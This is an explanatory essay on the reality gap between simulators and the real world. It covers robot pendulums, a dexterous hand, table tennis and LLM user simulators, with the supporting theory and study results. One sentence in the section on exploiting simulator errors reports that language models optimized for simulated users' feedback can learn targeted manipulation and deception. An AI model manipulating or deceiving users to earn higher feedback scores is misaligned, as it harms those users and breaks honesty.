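# The reality gap for simulated people and for simulated physics

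## Reality gaps, the tools for crossing them, and how people differ

The reality gap is the loss in performance that appears when a policy trained in a simulator is used in the real world. The term comes from robotics. A simulator is a program that takes the current state of a system and an action, and computes the next state, such as where a robot arm will be in a hundredth of a second if its motors turn a certain way. A policy is the rule a robot, assistant or recommender uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Developers of chatbots and recommenders now build simulators of people as well, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) extends the roboticists' concern to them. Robotics has working methods for narrowing the gap, but it is an open question whether they also work for simulated people, and the answer may differ from method to method.

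*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in a policy's score between them. Here "reality gap" means the loss in performance, since a simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't make the policy perform worse.

Engineers usually obtain such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The policy acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward (a number for how well things are going), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises. The quantity to maximize is the expected return

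$$J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\xi$ for the simulator's settings (masses, friction, delays), $r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ for a discount that makes later rewards count less.

This takes many trials, which is the main reason for simulating. According to Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, simulated trials are cheap, fast and safe, they do not wear out the robot, and the simulator supplies exact values for things that are hard to measure on a real machine, such as the friction under a foot. One policy in the lecture took 18 seconds to train on a 2020 laptop. The case for simulating people is much the same. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversations with real users are costly to collect and hard to reproduce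 or scale.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Every simulator is wrong somewhere. In what Shi calls a parametric mismatch, the equation is right but a number in it is wrong, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. A non-parametric mismatch is an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the aerodynamics of a drone in wind. Either can stop a robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate, so that the policy sends motor commands too weak to get the robot moving.

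Such errors raise scores more than they lower them, because training selects whatever behavior scores well, whether it relies on an error or a real skill. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from evolutionary algorithms, which breed the best-scoring designs instead of using reinforcement learning but share this weakness. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in the 1990s, his simulator accumulated numerical errors during fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speed. In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The physics engine then pushed them back out, which moved them across the floor.

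Those are bugs, and a programmer can patch them. A subtler problem remains even when the errors are unbiased. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimization bias and illustrate it with a catapult. You are on Mars or on Venus, you do not know which, and a spring is about to shoot you straight up. You may set the spring's extension $\theta$, and you want to fly as low as possible. The height is

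$$h=\frac{k(\theta-x)^2}{2mg}$$

with your mass $m$, and with a stiffness $k$, a pre-extension $x$ and a gravity $g$ that depend on the planet. Suppose all your earlier trials happened to be on Mars. The best setting is then $\theta=x_{\text{Mars}}$, for a predicted height of zero. On Venus the same setting throws you into the air unless the two springs have the same pre-extension. Nothing in the Mars data was false. There was too little of it, and the setting fitted it too well.

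In general, let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be a policy's average score over $n$ sampled simulators. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

A policy's average score across the sampled simulators is an unbiased estimate of its expected score if the policy is fixed in advance. Choosing the policy after seeing the sample can only raise the top score, so the simulated result is biased upward. The expected bias shrinks as the number of sampled simulators grows.

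Policies can exploit errors in simulated people in the same way. Aljalbout and colleagues write that robot simulators usually reduce humans to agents with preset motion patterns and a few basic reactions, and a policy can come to depend on those wrong assumptions. The result can be worse in conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that language models optimized for simulated users' feedback can learn targeted manipulation and deception.

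### Five tools from robotics

System identification means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. The engineer runs experiments on the robot, records the motion, and picks the parameter values that reproduce the recording with the least error, typically the mean squared error. This works when the simulator's parameter values are wrong, but it does much less when the simulator leaves out an effect, because no choice of masses will make a rigid-body model bend. Aljalbout and colleagues note that in such cases engineers often train an additional model to correct the simulator's output.

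Domain randomization doesn't require exact parameter values. The engineer trains one policy over many simulators with varied parameters, so that at least one is likely to resemble the real system. Training maximizes an average over these simulators, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}[J(\theta,\xi)]$, and most of the skill lies in choosing the distribution $p(\xi)$. The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors, and Muratore and colleagues consider their work arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a robot. Engineers can fix $p(\xi)$ beforehand or update it with real measurements during training. Fixing it requires no real data but usually produces a somewhat worse policy.

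A policy with memory can use the history of the interaction to infer which system or person it faces. For example, a walking robot can learn about the floor from whether its feet slipped on the last three steps. In the usual method, which Shi describes, a "teacher" policy trains in simulation with access to the true parameters, which are unknown on the real robot. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent readings from the robot's own sensors, and the engineer puts the student on the robot. This method combines well with randomization, since a student trained on only one kind of floor would not learn to tell floors apart.

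Fine-tuning on the real system means continuing to train the policy after simulation, using data from its actual surroundings. The simulator's errors then matter less in the situations those data cover. But fine-tuning takes robot time and causes wear or, when the policy interacts with people, tries their patience while it is still learning. The simulator was meant to avoid these burdens.

Engineers can combine several of these steps in a loop that alternates between simulation and reality. They train a policy in simulation, run it in reality, refit the simulator to the results, and train again. One round is often too few because the data lack coverage, meaning they don't contain the situations that a new policy would create. Recordings of a robot walking contain little information about how it runs, so a simulator fitted to them becomes unreliable once a new policy makes the robot run. *Learning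 Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations* (2022) describes this loop, though with an ordinary physics simulator in place of reality and a learned model in place of the simulator. After each round of training, the researchers use the policy to gather new trajectories, then use those trajectories to correct the learned model near the states that the policy visits.

### Simulated users

A user simulator is a model that stands in for a person in training or testing. It comes in three forms, which appeared roughly one after another and are all still available.

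The oldest simulators are sets of rules. In an agenda-based simulator, the designer writes down a goal (a table for four on Friday) and rules for how the simulated customer works through what it still has to say. *MUSE* (2026) describes Schatzmann and colleagues' 2007 system as the most prominent of these. Rule-based simulators need few resources to run and give the same result every time, so they suit training and testing narrow systems for bookings or enquiries. They break down in open-ended conversation, according to *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), and someone has to write new rules for every new domain.

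Statistical models fitted to records of real dialogues don't require developers to write rules. Developers use them for the same kinds of training and testing when they want more natural replies and have the records to fit the models. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that these models need sufficient data and that their replies are harder to explain.

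Language models are now the usual choice for simulating users. A role-playing simulator is a language model instructed to act as a user, without training on records of real users. In the toolkit *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), the instruction consists of the task, an optional persona, what the user wants to find, and the conversation so far. Because this takes so little work, role-players are now used for nearly everything. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) lists generating synthetic conversations, reinforcement learning and evaluation among their uses. Sometimes the same model is used for two of these purposes. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for training agents on customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer both during reinforcement learning and in the final test. The agent's score is good, but we cannot tell from it how much the agent has adapted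 to that one simulated customer.

Language models playing users probably behave differently from real users. They know more than most people, so a simulated user may be what *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls a "superuser". Their makers have also trained them to be helpful and explicit, while real users, as Phan and colleagues observe, may be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative. The effect on test results is large. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a fixed agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading language models played the user. Two small pretrained models had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

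A fine-tuned simulator is a language model further trained on real users' messages. It receives the conversation so far and learns to produce the human's next message. In the same comparison, the purpose-built simulators, which were trained in a similar way, came within 10.3 points of the human figure. Phan and colleagues also trained agents against their own simulator, and these agents did better than agents trained against GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine other simulators. This result is encouraging, but the test included no real users.

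### The claim that people differ in kind

The claim that a person is not a pendulum needs to be more exact before anyone can test it. It has three parts.

People differ in what they want and in how openly they say it, so no single set of parameters describes them all. Individual drones also differ, and Muratore and colleagues report a project in which randomized training produced policies that worked across different physical drones. People may differ from one another in more ways than drones do.

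People also react to what they believe about the system that acts on them, which is called reflexivity. Drivers brake for a speed camera they think is working, but pass it at full speed once they hear the box is empty, though the box itself has not changed. In a physics simulator, the next state depends on the present state and the action, regardless of which policy chose the action. With people, one may need a response map, a function from the policy in use to the behaviour people show under it. A sceptic can reasonably reply that a belief is one more hidden variable, like the temperature inside a motor, and that a good enough model would include it, so the difference would be one of measurement. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can measure the belief, or predict it under a policy nobody has tried.

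Finally, the system can change the people. If a canteen salts its soup heavily for a few months, its regulars will find ordinary soup bland. A person's preference dynamics are the rule by which their tastes or aims change over time, including under the system's influence. Robots also change with use, but a worn gearbox does not alter what counts as walking well, whereas diners' tastes decide what counts as good soup. If the canteen measures its success by empty bowls, its score will rise as people get used to the salt.

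### Failures in principle and failures of effort

Even if all three parts are true, they might only make simulation harder. More data of the kind already collected, or more computing power, would fix a failure of effort but not a failure in principle. The simulation optimization bias is a failure of effort, at least as long as the real system comes from the same distribution as the training simulators.

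More data of the kind already collected may not identify the cause of a gap, as a physical example from Aljalbout and colleagues shows. A robot pushing a block across a table meets resistance, which may come from a heavy block, a rough table, or both. At a slow, steady speed, the force needed is $\mu m g$, the friction coefficient times the mass times gravity, so a block with twice the mass and half the friction coefficient needs the same force. Weighing the block would distinguish these cases, but a thousand more recordings of the same push would not.

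So a failure in principle may still be fixable, but fixing it takes a different kind of observation. For example, if an assistant never asks its users questions, its logs contain no answers, and collecting ten times as many logs wouldn't help. Getting those answers requires a new assistant that asks questions, which means trying an untested policy on real people. That may be acceptable for a restaurant booking but not for medical advice.

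Failures that more effort could fix and failures that are unavoidable in principle can occur in simulations of both physics and people. Aljalbout and colleagues describe robot parts that wear, links that bend under load, and properties that are hard to measure precisely and change over time. A battery's voltage depends on its load, temperature and age. Turbulent air is so sensitive to its starting conditions that even a perfect model would not reproduce a particular gust. The way customers word a complaint about a late parcel, however, may be quite predictable, given enough complaints. Whether more effort could fix a particular failure has to be shown case by case.

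## A pendulum and a robot hand: systems that stay fixed and can be measured

The tools from robotics are easiest to apply when the real system never changes and an engineer can run it as often as needed. A pendulum with a small motor at its pivot is one of the easiest cases. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum straight up, so the policy has to swing it back and forth until it is moving fast enough to reach the top, then balance it there.

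### Ten measured runs of a pendulum

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) uses this task to compare system identification with domain randomization. A second simulator stands in for the real pendulum, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5. The engineer initially assumes 1.0 for both. The two simulators share the same equations, so some setting of the training simulator reproduces the "real" pendulum exactly.

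The wrong assumption is costly, and the equation of motion shows why. Up to constants that depend on the pendulum's shape, it is

$$\ddot\varphi=\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\varphi+\frac{u}{m\ell^2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from upright, $u$ the motor's torque, $m$ the mass and $\ell$ the length. The quantity $m\ell^2$ is 4.5 for the hidden pendulum and 1 for the assumed one. The same torque therefore accelerates the hidden pendulum 4.5 times less than the policy learned to expect.

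To measure the hidden pendulum, Rizvi and Tomar apply random torques and record the angular velocity, with noise added to imitate a poor sensor. They then try every point on a 61-by-61 grid of masses and lengths between 0.3 and 3.0, and keep the pair that best predicts each next velocity from the previous reading. Random torques work here because gravity's pull in the equation depends only on the length, while the response to torque depends on $m\ell^2$. They can therefore use a recording that contains both effects to separate mass from length. The steady push on a block could not separate mass from friction, because a heavier block and a rougher table change the motion in the same way.

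Finally, they train a policy at the estimated values and score it on the hidden pendulum over 200 steps. The score is a penalty with a minus sign, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training simulator | Mean return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Assumed values, no measurement | −771 |
| Random values from the whole range 0.3 to 3.0, no measurement | −749 |
| Estimate from 5 measured runs | about −420 |
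| Estimate from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Ten runs close nearly all of the gap that measurement can close. In the second row, the random values include the true mass and length, yet the policy does no better, statistically, than one trained on the wrong assumption. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a single policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on every pendulum in it. They also found that randomizing around a measured estimate lowered performance by 18 to 35 points with a band of 20% on either side of the estimate, and by 165 to 198 points with a band of 50%.

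The estimates remain rather inaccurate. The assumed values are 1.12 away from the true ones, and after fifty runs the average error is still 0.64, mostly because noise in the readings biases the fit. The return stopped improving while the estimates were still far off, possibly because the policy depends more on $m\ell^2$ than on the mass and the length separately.

The figure of ten runs depends on the sensor noise. With twice the noise, identification needed closer to fifty runs, and with half the noise about five. When the hidden pendulum was closer to the assumed one (1.5 and 1.2), measuring it gained only 29 points. When it was further away (2.5 and 2.0) and the engineer had no measurements, some randomization did help, because only a wide band came near the true values. The widest bands may also have needed more training than they got.

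Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge their study's largest limitation, which is that their training simulator can represent the true system, while most simulators can't. They cite two robotics studies that seem to contradict theirs. In one, adjusting the simulator to suit the task could work better than matching the real dynamics. In the other, pushing the simulated robot with random forces worked about as well as adapting to the real one. In both studies, no setting of the simulator reproduced reality. Rizvi and Tomar therefore give modest advice, which is to measure the parameters you can and randomize over the remaining uncertainty.

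### A hand that learned from thousands of wrong simulators

Domain randomization became famous for its use on systems much harder to measure than a pendulum. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe an early case from 2016, in which Sadeghi and Levine trained a camera-guided drone entirely on computer-rendered scenes. They varied the rendering so heavily that the policy worked in real rooms with little difficulty. Other groups soon varied the simulated physics as well as the images.

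In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, got stuck or reached fifty successes in a row. OpenAI trained the control policy only in simulation. In each episode, the simulator randomly chose new values for the block's size and mass, surface friction, joint damping and motor strength, and added sensor noise, delays and random shoves. For the version that located the block by camera, it also varied the colours, materials and lighting.

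On the real hand, with sensors tracking the block, the policy made a median of 13 successful turns in a row over ten trials, compared with zero for a policy trained without any randomization. Trials of the policy trained with randomization ranged from 1 turn to the full 50, so luck probably affected its median a good deal, but luck doesn't explain the difference between the two policies.

Someone still had to choose the ranges. The real hand falls outside ranges that are too narrow, but the policy can't learn anything if they are too wide from the start. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used an algorithm called automatic domain randomization to choose them. It begins with a single simulator and no variation. Now and then it sets one parameter, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs. It widens the range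 if the policy does well enough and narrows it if the policy does badly, without using any measurements of the real hand.

The best policy from this process carried out the full solution of a maximally scrambled cube in two of ten attempts and got at least halfway in six. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges never got halfway, though the best policy had also trained for much longer. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube measured its face angles, so the policy's achievement was handling the cube. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full solution.

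Domain randomization spread despite the 20% success rate, which would be poor for a product. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to four-legged robots that walk over rough ground and drones that race at the level of human champions. Later projects have also returned to using real data, setting the randomization ranges from recordings instead of widening them blindly.

Wide randomization made the hand work but did nothing for the pendulum. Part of the reason is that nobody could write down the hand's true physics, so measurement could help less. The other part is that the hand's policy had memory. It was a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. When OpenAI trained a policy without memory for the 2018 task, the median fell from 13 turns to 3.5. After the recurrent network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from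 its internal state in about 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In effect, the policy had learned to do system identification while working. For the pendulum, Rizvi and Tomar used a standard learning algorithm whose policy normally sees only the current position and speed, which aren't enough to tell a heavy pendulum from a light one.

### Why randomization can work at all

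Training on thousands of wrong simulators and succeeding in the real world looks like good fortune. Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which it isn't. They treat each setting of the simulator as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The randomized simulator is then a set $\mathcal U$ of such processes, and the real world is one of them, $\mathcal M^*$. They define the gap of a policy $\pi$ as

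$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1)-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1).$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1)$ is the total reward $\pi$ can expect in the real system from the starting state $s_1$, and $V^*_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1)$ is what the best possible policy for that system would get. Chen and colleagues' gap is a stricter standard than the difference between a policy's real and simulated scores, because a policy that does equally badly in both places shows no such difference but still falls far short of the best possible policy.

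They study the policy that domain randomization aims for, the one with the highest average reward over all systems in $\mathcal U$. Their guarantee for it depends on three premises:

- The real system is in the set. Some setting of the simulator is exactly right, though nobody knows which.
- The system stays the same throughout an episode. Chance picks it before the first step, and nothing the policy does can swap it for another.
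- Every state can be reached again from every other. A policy that steers well needs at most $D$ steps on average to get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final.

They also assume that training finds the truly best policy for the average, which no practical algorithm promises.

Even a very simple control problem can require memory. Suppose a boat's rudder may be wired correctly or backwards. A policy without memory receives only the boat's current position and heading, so it gives the same command in both cases and keeps steering the wrong way in one of them. A policy with memory turns the wheel once, observes how the bow moves, and steers correctly from then on. Past observations help because they reveal how the rudder is wired. If that were known in advance, the current position and heading would be enough.

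The proof builds on this idea. Take some policy $\hat\pi$ that first tries actions whose results differ between the candidates, rules candidates out, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose its gap is at most $C$ on each of the $M$ systems in the set. The best-on-average policy $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has a total gap, summed over the set, no larger than that of $\hat\pi$. No single gap can be negative. So

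$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathcal M^*}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\le\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathcal M_i}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\le\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathcal M_i}(\hat\pi)\le MC.$$

If a sensible explorer exists, the trained policy can't be much worse than that explorer, so nobody needs to know what the policy does.

How small $C$ can be depends on how easily the candidates can be told apart. If every two of them differ by some fixed amount in at least one situation, the explorer settles the question early and makes few mistakes afterwards. The gap then grows only like a power of the logarithm of $H$, the number of steps in the episode. If some candidates are nearly identical, the bound is

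$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, the total loss grows as the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. In an episode four times as long, the policy loses about twice as much in total and half as much per step. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, so the dependence on $H$ can hardly be improved.

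These results concern very long interactions, so they offer less reassurance than they may seem to. The reward per step is at most 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$. With a hundred candidate systems, $D=10$, and the unstated constant in the bound set to 1, the bound drops below $H$ only after about 2.6 billion steps, which is ten months of continuous operation at a hundred decisions per second. Real policies do far better, as the hand did. The theorem explains why success is possible and what it depends on, but an engineer can't use it to predict how well a particular robot will do.

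The guarantee fails without the premise about reachable states. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives an example equivalent to a row of $M$ doors. The policy must pick one at the start and can never come back. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other rooms give nothing. The set contains $M$ systems, each with a different winning door. Before choosing, the policy has seen nothing that could distinguish them, and afterwards it can't act on what it has learned. A random guess is wrong with probability $1-1/M$, and a wrong guess loses nearly all the reward. Neither memory nor more training helps, because the policy can only find out which system it is in by making the irreversible choice. Robots seldom face this problem in the laboratory, where someone can pick up a dropped block, but a system that permanently changes what a person wants may face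 it routinely.

### When the true system is in the set but too rare

In practice the ranges are continuous, so the chance of drawing exactly the right friction coefficient is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore also require that systems close to the real one give the trained policy similar scores, and that randomization draw such systems reasonably often. Their bound then divides by the probability of drawing such a system. If an engineer doubles the range of each of five parameters, that probability can fall by a factor of 32.

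They give another small example to show that this is not just an artefact of the proof. A policy chooses repeatedly between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky one gives less than 1/4 in every system except one, where it gives 1. A few tries would reveal the exceptional system, and neither action is irreversible. But in all the ordinary systems, each try loses at least 1/4 compared with the safe action. If the set contains more than about four times as many systems as the episode has steps, the expected loss from a single try exceeds the expected gain. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the risky action. If the real system is the exceptional one, that policy loses 1/2 at every step, even though the set includes the real system.

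An obvious remedy is to use recordings from the real system to concentrate the randomization around plausible values. Engineers call this offline domain randomization, because they fit the distribution to existing data before training begins. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that describes the parameters $\xi$ by a bell curve $p_\phi$ with an adjustable centre and spread. It picks the curve that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

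$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_\phi\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

where $P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi$ moves from the recorded state $s_i$ to the recorded next state $s_i'$ after action $a_i$.

They prove that, as the number of recordings $N$ grows, the centre approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. In the limit, randomization reduces to system identification, which fits Rizvi and Tomar's finding that a measured pendulum needs no added variation. The result requires that the simulator family contain the true system, that all recordings come from that system, and that they include situations where different parameters produce different results.

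Fickinger and colleagues also describe what happens when the last requirement, coverage, is not met. The estimate approaches a set of parameter values that fit the recorded situations equally well, and more recordings of the same kind will not narrow that set. For the block on the table, the set contains every combination of mass and friction with the same product. A policy trained with the wrong combination would push the block slowly without trouble but misjudge the force needed to accelerate it. If the simulator cannot represent the true system at all, the estimate still converges, but to whichever parameters come closest to explaining the data. The theorems are about recovering parameters, and the parameters that best fit old recordings may poorly predict what a new policy will encounter.

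### Where physics breaks the ideal

No robot simulator reproduces the real robot exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues identify contact as a major source of error. When a finger touches a cup, both surfaces deform, the friction changes with speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators replace this with a few contact points or with imaginary springs and dampers. The simulation may then produce forces that don't exist, or show the hand holding a grip that would fail in reality. Soft objects cause similar errors because most robot simulators treat everything as rigid.

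Motors are another source of error. Simulators typically model a motor as delivering the requested torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, don't respond to very small commands, and have play in their gears. A manufacturer's controller usually sits between the policy and the motor, and it smooths and limits the commands in ways that the vendor often doesn't let customers inspect. Engineers can't write equations for a controller they can't inspect, but they can record its output.

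Wear and heat also violate the premise that the system stays fixed, but only mildly. A gearbox wears over months, while an episode lasts seconds or minutes, so the robot is practically constant while a policy estimates its properties. Engineers can measure the robot again next month to account for any wear.

The simulator doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a learned model that was accurate near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than one that was uniformly accurate. In another project, choosing simulator parameters by the control performance they produced worked better than using the most likely values. These results qualify the advice to measure first, because measurement matters only as far as it changes what the policy does.

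When no parameter settings make the simulator accurate enough, engineers use learned corrections. One approach corrects the simulator's output. For example, a neural network can add the aerodynamic forces on fast drones that the standard equations miss. The other approach corrects the actions that go into the simulator. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a humanoid robot that imitates athletes' movements from video.

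They first train a policy in an ordinary simulator, run it on the real robot and record the motion. Then they replay the recorded actions in the simulator, where the simulated robot soon drifts away from the recording. A correction model learns by reinforcement learning to adjust each action so that the simulated robot stays with the recorded one. In symbols, the corrected simulator computes

$$s_{t+1}=f^{\mathrm{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

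where $f^{\mathrm{sim}}$ is the original simulator and $\pi^{\Delta}$ the correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction learns to weaken the leg commands, and the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one did. The team then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. On the real robot they leave the correction out, since reality already supplies the weak motors.

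To compare the action correction with system identification, Gao and colleagues trained in one simulator, IsaacGym, and used a second, IsaacSim, in place of the real robot, as Rizvi and Tomar did. They replayed one second of motion and measured how far the simulated body ended up from where it should have been. The average error was 80.8 millimetres without any correction, 77.6 after fitting the masses, the centre of gravity and the motor gains, and 37.9 with the action correction. Over a quarter of a second, the three errors were almost the same, because errors need time to build up. They searched only a limited set of parameter values, and a finer search might have done somewhat better. But fitting helped much less here than it did for the pendulum, where fitting two numbers closed nearly the whole gap.

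Correction was harder on the real robot. Training a correction for all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but the violent movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team instead corrected only the four ankle joints, where an unusual linkage made the simulator especially inaccurate. This took 100 clips. With the correction, the average error in a kick fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. In a basketball player's celebration that was not in the correction model's training data, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. The second result matters more because it suggests that the model had learned something about the ankles and had not just memorized the clips. But these are two movements on one type of robot, and the only comparison was with the uncorrected policy.

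More recordings of the same kind might not have helped much. In the tests between simulators, Gao and colleagues increased the data for the correction tenfold, from 4,300 to 43,000 samples, and the final policy's error fell by only 0.65%. But for the joints they never corrected on the real robot, the obstacle was the difficulty of collecting data, and a laboratory with more robots to spare could have collected the clips.

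## Robot table tennis: human players who change how they play

A simulator for robot table tennis has to model the human player as well as the physical objects. The ball, table and robot arm follow equations whose parameters engineers can measure. The player chooses where to hit the ball, and that choice depends partly on what the robot just did. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained a robot at Google to play a cooperative version of the game, in which the robot and the player try to keep a rally going as long as possible.

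The problem was circular because training in simulation required a model of how people play with a robot, and fitting that model required recordings of people playing with a robot. An untrained robot misses the ball, so the rally ends after one hit and the recordings don't show how the person would have responded to a return. More recordings of first hits would not fix this lack of coverage.

### Refitting the player after every session

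The researchers started with a crude model of the player and improved it together with the robot:

1. A player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing, and cameras record their flight.
2. The researchers reduce the recordings to a ball distribution, which consists of sixteen numbers.
3. A policy trains in simulation by returning balls drawn from that distribution.
4. The policy continues training on the real table while the same player rallies with it, and the cameras record everything the player hits.
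5. The researchers add these hits to the earlier recordings, compute the sixteen numbers again, and put the fine-tuned policy back in the simulator to train against the new distribution.

Each policy trained in simulation three times, and each time a session of about two hours with the player followed.

The sixteen numbers are the smallest and largest values of eight quantities: the ball's starting position in three dimensions, its starting velocity in three dimensions, and the two coordinates of the point where it lands on the robot's side. The starting values come from a search for the simulated flight that passes closest to the recorded one. In the simulator the ball obeys

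$$\ddot{\mathbf x}=\mathbf g-K_d\,\lVert\dot{\mathbf x}\rVert\,\dot{\mathbf x}$$

where $\mathbf x$ is its position, $\mathbf g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $K_d$ a drag constant that depends on the air and on the ball's size and mass. With the researchers' values, drag on a ball moving at 7 metres per second is about 70% as strong as gravity.

The simulator draws each ball at random from these ranges, independently of the previous one. The simulated player is therefore little more than a ball machine with varied settings. It has no intentions, never tires and puts no spin on the ball. Most importantly, its next ball doesn't depend on the robot's last return, whereas a real player's does. The model reflects this dependence only when the researchers refit it. Each refit is in effect one measurement of the response map, taken at the policy the player has just faced.

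The players changed how they hit the ball once they were rallying with the robot. The instructions for the first recordings were to lob the ball over the net, and every ball one player hit left the racket moving upward at 1.25 metres per second or more. When that player rallied with the robot, some balls left the racket moving downward at up to 1.56 metres per second, and the highest sideways speed rose from 1.70 to 3.05 metres per second.

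To simulate the physics, Abeyruwan and colleagues used the methods that had worked for the pendulum and the hand. They measured the delays in the cameras and motors and added random noise to the ball's simulated position. When they left the delays out of the simulator, transfer to the real robot failed completely.

The policy received only the last eight readings of the ball and the robot's joints, which cover about a tenth of a second. That is long enough to predict where a ball is going but too short to reveal a player's habits. The policy could therefore adapt to a player only through training, unlike OpenAI's robot hand, which could estimate the size of a block while handling it.

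### Five players and a blind test

Five non-professional players took part, four of whom had co-written the paper. Each trained a separate set of policies, which took roughly 20 hours per person including the tests. The main comparison was with a baseline that trained in simulation on the first human model only, then practised on the real table for as long as the refitted policy did in total. The players then tested the policies in random order without being told which was which.

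With the refitted policies, rallies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. These figures count both players' hits, so the robot hit the ball about 11 times in an average rally. They also somewhat overstate how well every policy performed, because the researchers reported only the 50 longest rallies from each test.

| Players | Rally length with refitting, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
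| Two beginners | about 70% longer |
| Two intermediate players | about 175% longer |
| One advanced player | much shorter |
| All five together | about 9% longer, not statistically significant |

The overall figure is so small because the advanced player's rallies were the longest and count most in the average. Without that player, the advantage of refitting is large and statistically significant. But excluding the only exception among five players is generous to refitting, especially since there was time for only one complete training run per player and method. The results are good evidence that refitting can help, but they give little indication of how often it does.

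Abeyruwan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the exception. The refitted policy's first return to the advanced player was fast and had topspin, which makes a ball dip and then shoot forward off the table. The player hit it back even faster, also with topspin, and the robot then hit the ball past the end of the table. The simulator didn't model spin, so the policy could learn about it only in the short sessions on the real table. If this explanation is right, the policy's own returns led the player to hit shots the robot couldn't handle. The researchers say they could not fully explain the result, and repeating the training would have taken many more hours of play.

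Two other participants also tested each policy. Refitted policies kept about 70% of their performance with these new partners, against about 30% for the baseline. Even the policy that had done badly with the advanced player who trained it beat its baseline with the new partners. Refitting probably helped because it widened the range of balls in training. A policy that practised only against one person's lobs and then adapted to that person's game would be poorly prepared for anyone else. However, the new partners came from the same group of five and were already used to the robot, having spent hours training policies of their own.

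### A better model of the player, or more rounds of training?

The loop both improves the human model and sends the policy back and forth between simulation and reality. To separate the effects of these changes, Abeyruwan and colleagues trained another policy with the nearly final human model from the start. This policy went through simulation once and then had only 35% of the practice time on the real table.

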